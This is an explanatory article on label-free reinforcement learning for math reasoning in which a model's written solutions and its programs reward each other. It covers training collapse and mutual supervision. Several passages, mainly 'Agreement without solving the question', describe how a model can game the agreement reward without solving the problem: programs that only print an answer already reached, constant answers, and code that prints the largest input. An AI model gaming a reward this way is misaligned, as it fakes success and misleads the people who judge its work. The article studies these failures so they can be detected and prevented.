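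For training, the model writes five solutions to each prompt, and the software chooses one as preferred and one as rejected. The model then learns to make solutions like the preferred one more likely. The paper describes no answer key for the training questions, so in that sense the method trains without labels.

However, the method still relies on outside supervision. PairRM, a small model trained on human preferences, chooses the preferred and rejected solutions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, writes five alternative solutions, and a step's own score depends on how often the step appears in them. This contradicts the paper's claim that the method works "without requiring stronger model annotations or external oracles". The alternatives may help catch some misreadings of the question that running the code cannot, since Claude Code interprets the question separately.

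The paper reports that Llama 3 8B rose from 21.4% to 38.4% on MATH and from 54.8% to 69.9% on GSM8K, but another table lists the same base model at 56.1% on MATH and 80.1% on GSM8K. An appendix also describes the step score differently, as the share of repeated executions that give the expected result. The abstract reports 50.1% on a physics benchmark, but the paper has no table of results for it.

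One of the paper's own examples is a stronger reason for doubt. It presents a solution of

$$1\tfrac{1}{6}\,w = 4\tfrac{2}{3}$$

as reasoning in which code can verify every step. The solution begins by multiplying both sides by w and arrives at 7/6 = 14w, which would make w equal to 1/12. The correct answer is 4. Any program that computed both sides of the original equation with w = 1/12 would have exposed the error.

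## What repeated training does to shared and separate mistakes

Unlike a check alone, a reward changes the model, which then produces the answers for the next round of training. A small advantage for one answer can therefore grow over many rounds. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates the direction of this change.

### A small model of two formats

Take a single question. Let wₐ be the share of written solutions that end in answer a, and pₐ the share of programs that print it. If software rewards a written solution for matching a randomly chosen program, its average reward is pₐ. Suppose each training step multiplies every share by the exponential of its average reward, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

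$$w_a' = \frac{w_a\,e^{p_a}}{\sum_b w_b\,e^{p_b}}, \qquad p_a' = \frac{p_a\,e^{w_a}}{\sum_b p_b\,e^{w_b}}$$

First, suppose an addition error is common in the written solutions to Ana's question but rare in the programs. Of the written solutions, 40% end in the correct $126,000, 50% in $116,000, and 10% in scattered answers that match no program. Of the programs, 70% print 126000 and 5% print 116000. Before rescaling, the correct written answer has a weight of 0.40 × e^0.70 = 0.806, the wrong one has 0.50 × e^0.05 = 0.526, and the scattered answers, which earn no reward, stay at 0.10. After rescaling, the correct share is about 0.56 and the wrong share about 0.37. If training had instead rewarded the written solutions for matching each other, the correct share would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.39.

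Now suppose that the model usually applies the yearly raise only once in both formats. The correct answer comes from 35% of the written solutions and 30% of the programs, while $124,000 comes from 55% and 60%. The correct written answer's weight becomes 0.35 × e^0.30 = 0.472, and the wrong one's becomes 0.55 × e^0.60 = 1.002. The remaining 0.10 again gets no reward. After rescaling, the correct share falls to about 0.30 and the wrong one rises to about 0.64.

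| Training steps | Addition error: correct written solutions | Addition error: matching pairs | Misreading: correct written solutions | Misreading: matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 31% | 35% | 44% |
| 1 | 56% | 45% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 85% | 77% | 16% | 71% |
| 5 | 97% | 95% | 4% | 92% |

The average reward is the share of pairs that match. It rises in both cases, so someone who watched only the reward could not tell which model was learning the right answer.

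Each training step multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong written solutions by e raised to the correct answer's share among the programs minus the wrong answer's share. This factor is e^0.65, or about 1.9, for the addition error and e^−0.30, or about 0.74, for the misreading. An answer's share grows relative to the alternative's in one format only if it is already the more common of the two in the other format.

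Training also makes written solutions and programs agree more often. After five steps, their answers match more than 90% of the time in both cases, so comparing them adds little over using either one alone.

### When one learner can rescue the other

Yang and colleagues proved a related result for two models that share no parameters and use each other's majority answers as pseudo-labels. Their proof follows one question, lumps all wrong answers together and assumes that both models learn at the same rate. If the models start with probabilities p_A and p_B of answering correctly, both end up always right when

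$$p_A + p_B > 1$$

and always wrong when the sum is below 1. A model that learns only from its own majority ends up right only if it starts above one half.

Suppose one model's probability of a correct answer starts above one half and the other's starts below. Training on the first model's labels, which are usually correct, raises the second's probability, while training on the second's labels, which are usually wrong, lowers the first's. Whichever probability is closer to one half crosses it first, and then both move in the same direction. In the addition-error example, the starting probabilities of 0.40 and 0.70 add up to 1.10, so the lower one crosses first and both formats would end up right. In the misreading example, 0.35 and 0.30 add up to 0.65, so both would end up wrong.

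The benefit can be large if the two learners are good at different questions. Yang and colleagues give an extreme case in which one model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half, and the other model's accuracies are reversed. Each would end up right on half of the questions by learning alone, and on all of them by learning from the other. But the exchange can also harm the better learner. If the two start with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.70 of giving the right answer, the second would have reached it alone, but learning from the first lowers its chance of being right.

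The condition is too strict when the wrong answers differ from one another. If both formats are right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer appears more than 5% of the time, the correct answer will win most votes, even though the two accuracies add up to only 0.80. But a model that consistently misreads a question tends to repeat the same wrong answer, so the proof gives little reason to expect the correct answer to win on questions the model misreads in both formats.

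### Agreement without solving the question

Rewarding a model when its written answer matches its program's answer reinforces anything that makes the two match. The easiest way to make them match is the one-line program described earlier, which only prints an answer the model has already reached in words. If such programs earn the reward, training makes them more common.

As in an ordinary check, the software can prevent this by hiding each solution from the model while it writes the other and by turning off reasoning in words before the program. Training this way requires a second full solution for every question, and a correct written solution gets no reward if its program fails. Hiding the text also doesn't completely separate the two formats, because the same model writes both and can learn habits that produce the same answer in two unconnected conversations.

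One such habit is giving the same answer to every question. *Co-rewarding* gives an example from training with majority votes. The task is to find the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model correctly simplifies the fraction to 109/33 and adds the two numbers to get 142, but then gives 0 as its final answer. If most solutions give 0, majority voting rewards each one that does. A program that computed the sum would reveal the error, but a model that also writes the programs could learn to make them print 0 too.

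Changing a program's inputs and running it again, as described earlier, exposes a constant answer, but this test also rejects some correct programs. If the question asked how much more Ana earns in her third year than in her first, the answer would be $4,000 whatever her first salary was. Changing several inputs in turn avoids this particular mistake but takes more runs. A model can also learn to pass the test without solving anything:

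```
salary = 40000
yearly_raise = 2000
print(max(salary, yearly_raise))
```

The output depends on the inputs, and a written solution that always ends in the largest number in the question would match it.

Code that copies the written steps is harder to detect because it does compute an answer. Even if the model can't see its written solution while writing the program, training may teach it to plan both the same way, since similar plans produce matching answers more often. A faulty plan would then appear in both solutions, just as it does when the code copies the written steps.

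Having a frozen copy of the model, or a different model, write the programs prevents the reward from making the programs more like the written solutions. The reward can still make the written solutions more like the programs, including their mistakes. If the frozen copy always gives Ana a single raise, training will teach the model being trained to do the same.

Freezing also stops the labels from improving. *Co-rewarding* tested this with written solutions only. When a fixed copy of the model supplied the pseudo-labels, their accuracy stayed nearly flat during training. When the copy was slowly updated toward the model in training, the labels became more accurate, and so did the model. Each update mixes about 1% of the current model into the copy early in training, and even less later. For Qwen3-8B trained on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 math questions, accuracy on GSM8K was 94.0% with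 the slowly updated copy and 88.4% with the fixed one. A slowly updated program writer could be a compromise, but it would eventually pick up whatever habits the main model learns.

A separate program writer needs its own memory and computation, and it may be weaker than the model it teaches. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model averaged 55.8% over seven benchmarks when the smaller one served only as a teacher, and 57.4% when both trained and supervised each other.

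### Rewording the questions

Researchers have not tested these safeguards by training written solutions and programs against each other. The closest experiments change the wording of the question or the model that answers it.

*Co-rewarding* compared several rewards that a model can produce from its own answers to the original questions, some based on majority answers and others on confidence. Training with any of them eventually led to collapse, on both DAPO-14k and the 7,500 MATH training questions. With majority voting, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the solutions became very short, and the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose a little, then fell almost to zero.

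Exchanging labels between the original and reworded questions kept training stable on MATH, but it still collapsed on DAPO-14k. The slowly updated copy remained stable on both. The results for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K show how much the training questions matter:

| Source of the labels | Trained on MATH | Trained on DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 90.1% | 64.1% |
| Majority answer to the reworded question | 91.3% | 75.9% |
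| Slowly updated copy | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| Slowly updated copy and rewording | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Answer key | 89.8% | 85.1% |

When trained on MATH, all the methods did about equally well on this benchmark, so a test using only that training set would have made rewording look safe. *Co-rewarding* offers one explanation, that MATH questions may allow more varied rewording.

Switching from a written answer to a program may change the model's response more than rewording the question does, because an interpreter does part of the computation. But the question usually stays the same, so the switch gives the model no new chance to read "every year" correctly. The experiment shows that two views of a question can still collapse when one model produces both, but it doesn't show whether written answers and programs would take longer to collapse.

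### Why many questions can collapse together

The two-format model above follows one question at a time, but in real training, an update for one question also changes the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) uses this to explain why label-free training can lead a model to give the same answer to every question. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that such training was stable with up to 128 questions but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

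Ding's mathematical model has N questions with two possible answers, yes and no. Let p be the model's probability of saying yes to one of them, and z the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that z is positive when the model leans towards yes. For question i,

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is a parameter that all questions share, such as a general preference for yes, and λ is the strength of its effect. If the software rewards the majority among three answers, the average push on a question is

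$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

which strengthens whichever answer is already more likely. Each question then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

where η is the learning rate and F̄ is the average push over all questions. The first term is the question's own learning, which slows down as the number of questions grows. The second comes from the shared parameter, which collects the push from every question and doesn't slow down.

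Suppose half the questions lean towards yes and half towards no. Their pushes cancel, so F̄ is zero. If chance produces slightly more yes answers in one batch, the shared parameter moves towards yes and makes yes more likely on every question. This imbalance grows while the model's probability of yes is between about 21% and 79%, and shrinks outside that range. With more questions, each takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow.

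This leads to a critical number of questions, above which they all end up with the same answer:

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^\star/F_0)}$$

F₀ is the push at the model's initial confidence, F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest possible push, and the constant 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, the formula gives a critical number of about 510 questions, and the simulations gave 536. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, the reward rose to 99.9% while accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Halving λ makes the critical number about four times as large.

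Ding also trained a small Transformer, the kind of network that language models use, to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. In one version, Ding ran the network a second time with the two halves swapped and subtracted the results, which cancels any general preference for one answer. That version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared preference back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough preference it happened in nearly every run.

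This is good evidence that a shared preference can cause collapse, but it is less useful for predicting when collapse will happen. Predictions from the untrained network were on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, which is no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

Making the answers more varied was not enough either. Ding added a bonus that kept yes and no equally common across questions. The network no longer gave one answer to everything, but it settled on another rule unrelated to the sums, and its accuracy still fell to chance. Similarly, if a model's written answers and its programs both gave the largest number in each question, the answers would vary and agree perfectly without the model solving anything.

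If Ding's explanation also holds for language models, code might weaken some of the shared preferences. A preference for answers that end in 0 can directly affect the last line of a written solution, but a program that adds up salaries prints their total regardless of that preference. A habit of treating every raise as a one-time raise, however, would affect both formats. If training rewarded this misreading on a few questions, the model could start to misread others that it used to read correctly. No experiment has tested this.

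### Similar and dissimilar partners

Before any training, Yang and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They drew one answer from each model for each of 500 MATH problems. The last column below is calculated from their published figures.

| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Matching answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B twice | 37.4% | 4.4% | 90% |
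| Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B | 39.6% | 4.4% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini | 44.6% | 4.0% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B | 37.0% | 2.4% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B twice | 25.4% | 5.2% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 1.8% | 96% |

When Qwen2.5-7B answered a problem wrongly twice, the two answers matched about 20% of the time, compared with about 6% when it and Llama 3.1 8B each gave a wrong answer. The chance that two wrong answers match is m in the earlier formula for agreement, and here it depends strongly on which model gives the second answer.

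Pairing Qwen2.5-3B with a model from another family didn't always help. Its agreement with MiniCPM3-4B or Phi-3.5-mini was slightly less reliable than agreement between two of its own answers. Both answers in these cross-family pairs were right less often, so matching wrong answers made up a larger share of all matches. The counts are small, since 4.4% is only 22 problems, but a second format that makes different mistakes could have the same drawback if it is much less accurate.

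During training, two models from the same family quickly came to agree on most questions. By the end, their majority answers matched on 79.8% of questions on average, compared with 68.4% for models from different families. When one of the two models from different families was given reworded questions, agreement fell to 60.4%. Across twelve runs, lower agreement was correlated with a larger gain over ordinary majority voting (r = 0.88). The runs also differed in which models supervised each other, so lower agreement may not be the cause of the larger gain.

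Training with majority voting eventually collapsed in these experiments, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B remained stable when they supervised each other. By the end of training, both were about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500 than the same models trained with majority voting. In the main results, however, Qwen2.5-7B is only two points better (76.4% compared with 74.4%), so the majority-voting score probably comes from a version saved before the collapse. Someone without an answer key would not know which version to keep.

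The stability may not carry over when one model writes both the solutions and the programs. Yang and colleagues' models have separate parameters, so an update to one leaves the other unchanged until the next round of rewards. With a single model, every reward for a written solution may also change the programs it writes. Using separate models for the written solutions and the programs would be closer to the method Yang and colleagues tested.

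### Keeping both formats in use

Training can also make a model stop using one of the formats. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained models to imitate solutions to GSM8K questions. They used two versions of the data, each with half the solutions in words and half in Python. Each question had a solution in only one format in the first version and solutions in both formats in the second.

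When the training data had one format per question, the model increasingly used only words or only code for each new question. Its first answers became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many answers was correct rose at first and then fell sharply. When the data had both formats for each question, the model kept using both, and that chance fell only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that data with one format per question provides no sound basis for choosing a format, so the model relies on accidental features of the question.

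A training loop is safer when it asks for both a written solution and a program for every question. It can lose this advantage if it keeps only the solutions that earn a reward, because many questions may then be left with one format. The software could instead keep or drop each question's two solutions together, though this would discard some correct ones.

Nguyen and colleagues let the model choose its format and didn't reward agreement between formats, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model keeps making different mistakes in each. Researchers could test this by setting aside questions with known answers, having the model solve them in both formats at regular intervals during training, and measuring how often both answers are wrong and identical. If this happens more often as the reward rises, the model is learning to make the same mistakes in both formats.
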